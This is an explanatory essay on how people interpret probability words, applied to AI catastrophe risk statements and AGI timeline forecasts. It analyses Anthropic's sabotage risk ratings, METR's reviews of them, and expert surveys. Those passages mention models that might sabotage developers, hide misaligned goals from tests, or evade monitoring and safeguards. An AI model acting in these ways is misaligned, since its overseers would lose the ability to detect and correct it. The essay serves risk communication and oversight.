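| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

Naming the IPCC did not remove the effect. Reversing the statement to use "likely" didn't help this time, perhaps because the sentence contained "not". Readers' concern about climate change hardly varied with the wording, and the differences could have been due to chance.

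The sixth experiment, with 873 people, did find an effect on concern, but its participants judged how much concern and action the statement was meant to provoke, whereas those in the fifth had reported their own concern. The experiments therefore show that "unlikely" sounds less like a warning, but not that it leaves readers less worried.

The sixth experiment also varied the size of the forecast change. For a British temperature rise above 2.3°C, which was less than many participants already expected, "unlikely" lowered the perceived agreement among scientists. For a rise above 4.1°C, it made no clear difference. Participants' own expectations may therefore also explain part of the result. Someone who expects a rise of more than 2.3°C will think that "unlikely" is wrong, and may assume that most scientists would think so too. Their answer about how many scientists agree would then partly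 reflect whether they agree themselves.

### "Likely" as the most probable of several outcomes

The quiz volunteers' median reading of "likely" was 75%, and official yardsticks also put the word well above 50%. Those numbers suit events that either happen or don't. But many forecasts are about an amount or a date, with a range of possible values, and people use "likely" differently in them.

Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022), in *What is a "likely" amount?*, showed this in six studies with 2,228 participants. In one, 187 people saw a bar chart of the possible costs of a Norwegian road project, with the most probable cost in the middle. Half of them labelled each of four cost ranges "likely" or "not likely", and the other half estimated each range's probability.

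| Cost range | Probability according to the chart | Called it "likely" | Average estimate of its probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than £80 million | 17% | 24% | 31% |
| £90–120 million | 42% | 95% | 57% |
| £100–110 million | 15% | 88% | 55% |
| More than £130 million | 18% | 28% | 37% |

None of the four ranges reached 50%, so none was "likely". Yet no participant called all four "not likely". Nearly nine in ten called the middle range of £100–110 million "likely", although it was slightly less probable than either extreme.

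Printing the percentages on the chart hardly helped. In another study, 43 people chose the single middle bar as the "likely" costs. Only ten of them gave its probability as the 15 or 16% shown on the chart, and most said it was more than 50%.

The last study used exam scores out of eight, where the most common score was not in the middle. Among 100 students, 25 had scored 7 and another 25 had scored between 1 and 4. Of the participants, 65% called a score of 7 "likely", but only 20% said this of a score between 1 and 4. Participants who answered three questions about the chart correctly showed the same pattern as those who made mistakes.

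"Likely" can mean that something will probably happen, or that it is the most typical of several possible outcomes, each of which may be improbable. The second sense is common in forecasts of dates. Someone who calls 2030 the likely year for AGI may mean only that it is the most probable single year, like the year in the title of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. A reader who assumes the first sense will infer a probability of about 75% when the forecaster might have given that year 10%.

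### What the speaker is trying to do

A phrase can also work as advice. Teigen and Brun asked people whether they would advise a patient to try a new migraine treatment. Nearly everyone who read that there was "some possibility" it would help said yes. Only a third of those who read that it was "quite uncertain" it would help did, although both phrases convey a probability of 30 to 35%. Of those given a number instead, 58% recommended the treatment. In a computer game that Juanchich and colleagues describe, people who read that a landslide was "unlikely" were less ready to leave the area than people who read that it had "a small probability".

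Speakers choose these phrases partly in response to other people's estimates. Juanchich and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to describe a 30% chance as "unlikely" after someone had estimated 50%, but as "a chance" after someone had estimated 10%. An AI researcher who calls a catastrophe "unlikely" may be disagreeing with a colleague who gives it 50%. A reader who never saw the colleague's estimate may conclude that the risk is negligible.

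Speakers also hedge to protect themselves. Ulmer and colleagues report that confident speakers are more persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong, and that hedged statements build more lasting trust. They also cite evidence that people hedge more when the consequences are serious.

With warnings, speakers often do the opposite and use stronger words. Patt and Schrag gave each of 152 science students in Boston one of four short surveys. Some students played a television forecaster and chose one of the IPCC's phrases to describe a 10% chance of either a powerful hurricane or early snow flurries. Others played viewers who heard that one of these events was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose a probability range. The forecasters tended to use stronger phrases for the hurricane than for the snow. The viewers gave the hurricane lower probabilities, most often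 choosing 1–10%, compared with 10–33% for the snow.

Patt and Schrag's explanation is that forecasters exaggerate the chance of disasters and viewers expect this, so the exaggeration and the viewers' correction roughly cancel out. An official scale removes only the exaggeration. Forecasters who follow it must use the same phrase for a 10% chance of a hurricane as for a 10% chance of snow, and readers who still correct for exaggeration will underestimate the chance of the hurricane. However, the surveys gave no figures for how often either event happens, so respondents may simply have thought hurricanes in Boston rarer than snow flurries.

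### Statements about a rare and very severe event

Human extinction caused by AI has never happened, and it would be as bad as any outcome for the people it killed. Its severity and lack of precedent push readers' interpretations of a probability phrase about it in different directions.

| Effect | Likely push on the reader |
|---|---|
| Severity | Up, if the reader thinks the writer is softening bad news; possibly down for life-threatening events |
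| Base rate | Down, if the reader thinks such events almost never happen; stronger for "possible" than for low-probability phrases |
| Direction | Little change in the number; "unlikely" brings to mind reasons why it won't happen, "a small probability" reasons why it might |
| "Likely" as most probable | Up, if the writer means only the most probable of several outcomes |
| Expecting exaggeration | Down, if the reader thinks people who warn of disasters overstate them |

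Severity and base rate oppose each other most directly. In Weber and Hilton's experiment, people gave worse illnesses higher numbers only after the researchers told them that the illnesses were equally common. Before that, people supplied their own base rates and gave worse illnesses lower numbers, which suggests that base rate has the stronger effect. Readers of a newspaper article about AI risk also have to supply their own base rates, since nobody can say how common AI catastrophes are. Most of them will therefore probably give a phrase a lower number than they would give it in a quiz.

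Readers who already expect a catastrophe are an exception. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of a Harvard audience before an event on AI risk. Half of them put the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at around 50% or more. In a 2023 survey, the median answer from AI researchers to a slightly different question was 5%. People who go to an event about AI risk probably worry about it more than most.

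Suppose readers average their own estimate with the phrase's usual meaning, as the base-rate experiments suggest, and, for illustration, give the two equal weight. If "possible" usually means 40%, a reader whose own estimate is 5% will take "an AI catastrophe is possible" to mean about 23%, while a reader whose own estimate is 50% will take it to mean 45%, about twice as high.

No published experiment seems to have tested how people read probability phrases about AI outcomes. The Harvard survey asked for probabilities and did not test phrases. Petridis and colleagues studied how AI models interpret phrases, but did not vary the event. The experiments on severity, direction and base rates used topics such as illnesses, floods and temperatures, none of them nearly as severe as extinction.

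The climate experiments are probably the best guide, because they also concern experts' warnings about future harm. Their results on scientific agreement may not carry over, though. Climate scientists largely agree that warming is happening, so a phrase that suggests dissent misleads the public. But a reader who takes "unlikely" as a sign that AI researchers disagree about catastrophe would be right. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' mean estimate was 16%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers.

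## Reading statements about the risk of AI catastrophe

Published statements about AI catastrophe usually leave out part of a complete forecast, and the probability phrase doesn't mean much until the reader fills in the missing part. Five questions help the reader do this.

1. What is the event? "AI catastrophe" can mean human extinction, a disaster that kills a large number of people, or an action by an AI system that makes such a disaster more probable later. The broader the event, the higher its probability.
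2. Over what period? A 0.1% chance per year comes to about 1% over ten years and nearly 10% over a century.
3. Conditional on what? Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance if companies build AGI this century, and gives a 50% chance that they do. That person puts catastrophe from AGI at 10% overall.
4. Whose probability is it? A person may be stating a belief, a group may have agreed on a wording, or a writer may be summarising what other people think.
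5. What band do the words allow? The readings that people give to the phrase, or to the nearest phrase that researchers have tested, are a starting point. Severity, base rates and the direction of the phrase then push individual readers away from those figures.

Summaries of expert opinion often don't make clear whose probability they give. The first *International AI Safety Report*, written by about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in January 2025, describes three views on whether people will lose control of AI within the next several years. Some experts think it implausible, some think it likely, and some see "a modest-likelihood risk" that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The report doesn't give the number of experts who hold each view, and "modest" could mean 5% or 25%.

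### What Anthropic rated in October 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rated the risk from its own models several times since 2025. In a pilot report published that October, Anthropic (2025) rated the "sabotage risk" from Claude Opus 4 "very low but not negligible". Sabotage risk is the chance of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", meaning harmful things that the model does by itself, against its developers' intentions.

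The event is much narrower than "AI causes a catastrophe". It excludes disasters in which people's harmful intentions play the central role and those to which Opus 4 contributed nothing. Someone who thinks AI will probably cause a catastrophe in the 2030s could accept the rating without contradiction.

Anthropic described the risk as it stood in the summer of 2025, but the word "later" sets no limit on when the catastrophe might come.

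The rating also depends on the model's limited abilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security that Anthropic called incomplete. Anthropic added that substantially weakening any one of these could raise the risk substantially. The rating covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had already released when it published the report.

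The rating is the judgment of a group that agreed on words but not on a number. Anthropic wrote that it did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough "to reach a consensus on a precise probabilistic estimate of risk". Sherman Kent's colleagues also agreed on the words "serious possibility" in 1951, but unlike Anthropic's staff, they did not realize that they had no common number.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the risk as "not completely negligible" in its summary and "not negligible" a few pages later, while their announcement of the report used "not fully negligible". A risk that is "not completely negligible" sounds nearly negligible, while one that is "not negligible" sounds as if somebody ought to deal with it. The writers probably intended no difference, but readers can't know that.

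### The band for "very low but not negligible"

Anthropic repeated the rating in February 2026 for a more capable model. The overview of its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 lists the overall risk assessment as "Very low but not negligible", with no number.

Anthropic did put a number on one intuition in that report, but a reader could easily mistake the number for a probability. Its researchers believed that none of the tasks used to train the model gave it much incentive to seek power. To check, they had an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, score each training environment from 0 to 100, and no environment that it managed to score got more than 18. The instructions call the score a "likelihood", but they describe 0 as "no concern at all" and 100 as "highly concerning", so an 18 is a level of concern rather than an 18% chance.

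The reader has to estimate a range for "very low". Adam Kucharski's quiz did not include it, but the nearest phrases were "highly unlikely" and "remote chance", each with a median reading of 5%, and "almost no chance", with a median of 2%. Few readings of any of these phrases were above 20%. A lay reader will therefore probably take "very low" to mean a few per cent.

Anthropic may have meant a much lower probability. Experts often use everyday words for risks well below 1%, as drug regulators do with "rare". "Not negligible" doesn't set much of a lower limit either, because the point at which a risk becomes negligible depends on the harm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which a writer could reasonably consider not negligible. A fair range might be one in a million to about 10%. A reader can conclude that Anthropic thought sabotage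 by its model improbable, but can't use the phrase to decide how much to spend on preventing it.

The Opus 4.6 report also changed the event slightly. Its introduction keeps the older wording about actions that "contribute significantly" to later catastrophes, but its overview defines sabotage as tampering that "raises the risk of future catastrophic outcomes". Under the overview's definition, no catastrophe has to happen. An action that raised the chance of a later disaster from 5% to 5.1% would count, although it would probably never contribute to one. Sabotage in this sense must be at least as probable as in the older sense, yet the rating is the same.

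### What METR's agreement means

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed several of these ratings, with access to evidence that Anthropic did not publish. People may take its agreement as confirmation of the level of risk. Bowman and colleagues wrote that METR's review of the pilot and an internal review both "endorse our assessment of the level of risk".

But METR did not settle on one phrase for that level. It called the risk "low" in the executive summary of its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and "very low" in the conclusions. It entered "Agree" beside the claim that the contribution to catastrophic risk was "very low", and elsewhere gave the report's key conclusion as "that sabotage risk is low". It left out "not negligible" each time. These statements would contradict each other if "low" and "very low" were two steps on a scale. METR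 was more probably using both loosely for "small enough", in which case a reader can't tell from its agreement which step Anthropic's risk was on.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. METR found no "critical" issues, which it defined as those severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the key conclusion. Its agreement therefore means that it looked for a flaw big enough to overturn the conclusion and didn't find one, and METR and Anthropic could still hold probabilities that differ tenfold.

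In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but found significant issues with the reasoning. It was "Uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from the company's tests. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it wrote the report, so the two ratings rest on different information even though their wording is identical.

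METR also pointed out that Anthropic had not said, even roughly, how often a model would have to misbehave before the misbehavior counted against the claim that the model had no dangerous goals. With such a figure, outsiders could have checked the claim later without needing an overall probability.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a general risk report that rated the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research and development as "very low". In May, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but thought the report's evidence inadequate to support it. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only had the report to go on. It was persuaded by its own later tests of the model and by the absence of any public sign that the model had automated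 a key field. Because METR used other evidence, its agreement is more valuable as a second opinion on the risk, but it does not endorse Anthropic's argument.

Anthropic also had some control over what METR could publish. It had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviewed a later report. The reviewers stated that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions during its checks. They called their review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

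### From "very low" to "low" in August 2026

That later report appeared in August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's separate claims about the models pointed to "very low", but that the company settled on "low" because it had become less certain.

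Greater uncertainty is a legitimate reason to raise a small probability. Suppose an argument implies that a risk is 0.1%, and the person making it is 90% sure it holds. If it fails, the risk might be 10%. The overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 10%, or about 1.1%. This is more than ten times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

It is harder to say how much the risk rose. If, for illustration, "very low" covers 1 to 10% and "low" covers 5 to 20%, the risk could have risen from 1% to 20% or stayed at 7%. Another of Anthropic's risk documents uses the same phrase for a risk that has risen, rating the overall risk "Very low, but higher than for" earlier models. As with the CIA's "added emphasis" in May 1951, the reader learns that the risk rose but not by how much.

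The event being assessed may also have changed. The contents list of the February Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026) calls this threat "Sabotage", and that of the August Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". The August description of the threat refers to future "significantly harmful" outcomes, while the Opus 4.6 report refers to "catastrophic" ones. If the new description also covers less severe harms, the probability would be higher even for an unchanged model.

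"Low" may describe expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity. Mowshowitz explains that in August Anthropic defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that its safeguards fail to prevent. A 1% chance of a disaster that kills a million people and a 0.01% chance of one that kills 100 million both come to 10,000 expected deaths. Under this definition, a reader can't turn "low" into a percentage chance without also knowing the severity.

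METR published two reviews of the August report, in October and November. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) sums up the first as questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low. In the second, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on 15 July were "low", but thought it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

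| Anthropic's document | What Anthropic rated | Rating | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, calling it both "low" and "very low" |
| Opus 4.6 report, February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed, partly because weeks had passed without major incidents |
| Risk report, February 2026 | Catastrophe from automated research | Very low | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
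| Risk report, August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low | Low, with doubts about the method |
| Risk report, August 2026 | Catastrophe from automated research | Low | Agreed, but thought an early warning threshold had plausibly been crossed |

The evidence for a rise in risk is Anthropic's change to its own rating. METR's "low" in 2026 does not by itself show a rise, because METR had used "low" and "very low" interchangeably in 2025.

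### How words compound

Arguments about catastrophe often multiply several probabilities, so uncertainty about what each probability phrase means compounds. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August report splits each kind of misalignment risk into the probability that the problem exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

In a simpler argument of the same form, a catastrophe needs three things to happen, and the writer rates them "low", "low" and "very low". The bands are only illustrative.

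| Step | Bottom of band | Top of band | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, "low" | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Second step, "low" | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Third step, "very low" | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| All three | 0.0025% | 0.4% | 160 |

Two readers who accept the argument could put the probability of catastrophe at one in 40,000 and one in 250. If readers interpret each phrase independently, few will end up near either extreme. The middle 80% of estimates would then span only about a tenfold range, assuming every value in a band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale. But someone who places "low" at the bottom of its band probably does the same with "very low". If readers are fully consistent in this way, the middle 80% would span a nearly sixtyfold range.

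Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's argument on this ground. Anthropic judged its safeguards "somewhat likely" to limit the harm from severe misalignment that was widespread in a model's behaviour but unnoticed. Mowshowitz replies that if such a problem existed, the company must already have failed to detect it, so it would probably fail to limit the harm too. A safeguard that works 90% of the time in general may work far less often in cases where the earlier steps have happened.

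Several weak phrases can also support a strong one. Anthropic's August report calls this unnoticed, widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and its contents list shows four supporting claims, two of which use "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" 30%, and that a person who starts at 50% would reach each of these figures from that line of evidence alone. If the four lines are independent, their odds multiply:

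(0.2/0.8) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.3/0.7) × (0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.011

"Very unlikely" describes this probability of about 1% well. But if all four depend on the same assumption, the probability may be no lower than 20%. They do share an assumption, at least in part. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic itself acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if its models were good at hiding what they do.

Probabilities also add up when a catastrophe can happen in several ways. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report listed eight pathways to sabotage, and METR agreed that showing a low contribution from each would show a low risk overall. If each pathway independently had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. The inference works only if "low" means a probability several times smaller for each pathway than for the total.

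The pilot's summary breaks this rule in the other direction. Anthropic described several kinds of sabotage threat as "low" risk but rated sabotage risk as a whole "very low". The whole can't be less probable than any of its parts, so "low" and "very low" can't have been two steps on one scale. Mowshowitz makes the same point about the August report. Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", so the total had to be at least "low" regardless of the other claims.

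### Numbers from differently worded questions

A number is more precise than a phrase, but it still needs an event, a period and a condition. In 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reported a figure far higher than most people would call "low". This does not contradict Anthropic's rating, because the researcher was giving a personal view about AI in general, while Anthropic was rating its own current models. The headline doesn't say by when this could happen, and "could" leaves it unclear whether the 10% applies to AI killing everyone or only to AI becoming capable of it.

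Surveys can avoid these problems by asking everyone the same question, but then the answers depend on which question is asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The 5% median and 16% mean for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment come from this survey. It used three wordings of the question, and different respondents saw different wordings.

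| What respondents gave a probability for | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control should not get a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general. Its median is twice as high. Naming a specific cause probably made extinction easier to imagine, and nobody saw both versions, so nobody could notice the conflict.

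Adding a 100-year deadline to the question left the median at 5%. Perhaps respondents thought that nearly all of the risk falls within a century. Or they may have paid little attention to the period, in which case their answers to the question with no deadline would not really be estimates for all time.

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% exaggerates the difference between the answers, since the means differ by only about three points. People answer such questions in round numbers, as Kucharski's volunteers did, so a median often jumps from one round number to the next when a modest share of people change their answers. However, a newspaper could fairly report either median as the chance that experts give to extinction from AI. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction also ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the question, so reports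 that "over a third" or "half" of AI researchers see such a chance can both come from this survey.

### Numbers from different answer scales

The format of the answer can matter far more than the wording of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this on members of the public as part of the work described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). People who answered in percentages gave a median chance of about 5% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the researchers asked for the answer as "1 in X", the median was about one in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller.

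Most people in both groups had probably never put a number on the question and were influenced by the scale, since the two groups can hardly have held such different beliefs about AI. A percentage scale suggests whole numbers, so someone who thinks extinction extremely improbable may type 1 or 2. Even 1% is 150,000 times the median on the other scale. A "1 in X" scale suggests that very large values of X are sensible, and someone with only a vague sense that extinction is improbable can as easily write a million as a thousand.

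Many people seem to use "5%" to mean roughly "a small chance" rather than one in twenty. If the public gives extinction a 5% chance in a poll, that is therefore weak evidence that people think it more likely than a one-in-a-thousand event, unless the pollsters also asked them to compare the two.

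## Reading statements about when advanced AI will arrive

A timeline forecast spreads probability over many years, but people usually report it as a single date. Even if nobody changes their mind, that date can shift by years or decades depending on which point of the distribution the reporter picks, how the question was asked, and what the forecaster counts as advanced AI.

### Two dates from one forecast

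Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster gives the arrival of AGI these chances:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| 2026 | 12% | 16% |
| 2027 | 18% | 34% |
| 2028 | 16% | 50% |
| 2029 | 12% | 62% |
| Later or never | 38% | – |

The single most likely year is 2027, but the forecaster gives only a 34% chance that AGI will have arrived by the end of it. The median is the end of 2028. "AGI will most likely arrive in 2027" and "AGI will probably not arrive by the end of 2027" both describe this forecast correctly. Many readers take "likely" to mean a better than even chance, so they would think the two statements came from people who disagree.

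Most AI timelines have a mode earlier than their median. A milestone can't arrive before today, but it could take many decades, so the yearly chance tends to rise quickly to a peak and then fall slowly.

The median also moves later as time passes without AGI. If 2025 and 2026 pass without it and the forecaster learns nothing else, the later years, which held 84% of the probability, now hold all of it. The new median is where the old running total reaches 16% plus half of 84%, or 58%. That point is about two-thirds of the way through 2029, eight months later than the old median. The chance of AGI in 2027 has also risen, from 18% to 18/84, or 21%. A reporter could therefore truthfully write either that the forecaster had pushed the date back or that the forecaster now thought 2027 more probable.

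### Why *AI 2027* has that year in its title

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI learns to automate programming early in 2027 and far surpasses people at every mental task by the end of the year. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is a leading competitive forecaster.

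A note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's modal year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". When the scenario was published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

Lifland explained the choice of year in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. When the team began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median. His median had moved later by the time they published, but everyone on the team still thought 2027 was at or near the most probable year, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting. At the launch, Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote the final text, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means that events had about a one-in-five chance of moving that fast or faster.

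People who knew only the title missed all this. In late 2025, Kokotajlo remarked that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) included the remark and the reply "bro what" from an OpenAI employee.

The title has a reasonable defence. A story needs a date, the mode is a fair choice, and people need to hear about a danger that might come early even if it probably won't. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues against naming a single year. He writes that academics may hope people will take a named year as a median, but most people treat it as the moment when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Ord expected many people to dismiss the scenario if 2027 passed quietly. The defence justifies setting the story in 2027, but not giving the year in the title without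 its probability. Even a subtitle such as "a one-in-five scenario" would have answered most of the objection.

### Comparing an old mode with a new median

By January 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AGI later than they had at publication. The *Guardian*'s story on the change, reprinted in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by reporting that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie, an Irish technology site, wrote that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027" and had moved its forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

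The team replied on 27 January in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They objected that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that the team was once confident of a 2027 date. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old mode with a new central estimate, and had treated dates on the project's website as Kokotajlo's, although the site had calculated them from Lifland's assumptions. The team admitted that the comparison was "tricky" to get right, because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently.

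They also published a history of their medians. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 dates come from applying the shift of about a year and a half they reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
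| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between publication and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had lengthened, but describing this as a move from 2027 to 2034 makes the change look like seven years. Comparing modes gives the smallest change. Ord reports that the peak of Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026 was 2028, one year later than the 2027 in the title.

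The phrase "the early 2030s, rather than in 2027" also makes the delay in Lifland's coding forecast sound like five years, when it was roughly two. His median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030 at publication, and in January his median for a slightly weaker milestone, the "automated coder", was early 2032.

The 2034 figure had another problem. The website's default dates were what the team's model produced when every input had its median value, not medians of anyone's forecast, and the two can be quite different. For example, a project might have two stages, each equally likely to last one, two or nine years. With both stages at their median of two years, the project lasts four years. But the nine equally likely combinations last 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, so the median is ten.

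Later in 2026 the forecasts moved back toward 2027. In April the team cited faster-than-expected progress in AI coding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would likely arrive in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance, depending on the author, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The post's subtitle is "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Someone who read only headlines would have seen the date go from 2027 to the 2030s and back within about a year and a half.

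If AGI arrives in 2027, that will not show that the authors were confident of it in 2025, because events with a one-in-three chance happen about a third of the time.

Dates forecast before and after August 2026 are also not strictly comparable. The team acknowledged in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it had never made clear whether its forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. Its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A reader who thinks a deliberate pause is fairly probable should therefore expect later dates, even if they accept the rest of the team's model.

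### What "65% of the pace" means

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the pace forecast in the AI 2027 scenario, and that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on track.

The 65% is a speed relative to the scenario, not a probability or the share of predictions that came true. For each measure, the graders worked out how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, so 1 means on pace and 0.5 means half as fast. The results varied a lot between measures. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes real software bugs, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in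 October 2025, four months later than forecast.

The single figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. They grouped them into categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power, and they did not want one topic to dominate. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. On how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most for the scenario's plot, progress was only 17% of what the scenario had forecast. The reply was that company revenue is a better sign of real usefulness and had since overtaken the scenario's forecast. The 17% is also low partly because the team had lowered its baseline, the estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

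By July 2026 the graders' preliminary figure was about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%.

Dividing the time remaining by the pace converts a pace into a date. The start of 2027 is 21 months after publication, and the end is 33 months after. At 65% of the scenario's pace, these become about 32 and 51 months, so the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

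A pace of 65% of the scenario's is close to what Kokotajlo had expected. The scenario's date, the middle of 2027, was 27 months after publication, and his median, the middle of 2028, was 39 months after. If progress had been a steady fraction of the scenario's, his median implied a pace of about 27/39, or 69%. Lifland's median of 2031 implied about 36%. These estimates are rough because progress in the scenario accelerates, but they suggest that 2025 went about as Kokotajlo's median implied and a good deal faster than Lifland's. Someone who grades the scenario as the authors' central forecast will miss this and may take 65% for a failed forecast.

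### Asking for a date or asking for a chance

The form of a question can change the answer even when everybody uses the same definition. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of its arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive within fixed numbers of years.

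In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, half the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of advanced AI, and their median answer was 40 years. The other half estimated the chance of it arriving within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. From the same survey, one reporter could have written "researchers think it's an even bet within 40 years" and another "researchers think it probably won't happen within 40 years".

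*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that asking for the probability of an event by a given year is logically equivalent to asking for the year by which the event reaches a given probability, since both ask for points on the same curve. Respondents nonetheless gave different forecasts under the two forms on every prediction question. Earlier studies of forecasting had found the same effect but had not established which form gives more accurate forecasts.

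Later surveys also found that respondents predict earlier arrival when asked for dates than when asked for chances. In a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), timelines were 57% shorter when respondents were asked for dates. In the 2023 survey that also asked about extinction, Grace and colleagues found that the even-odds date was 17 years away for those asked for dates and 34 years away for those asked for chances.

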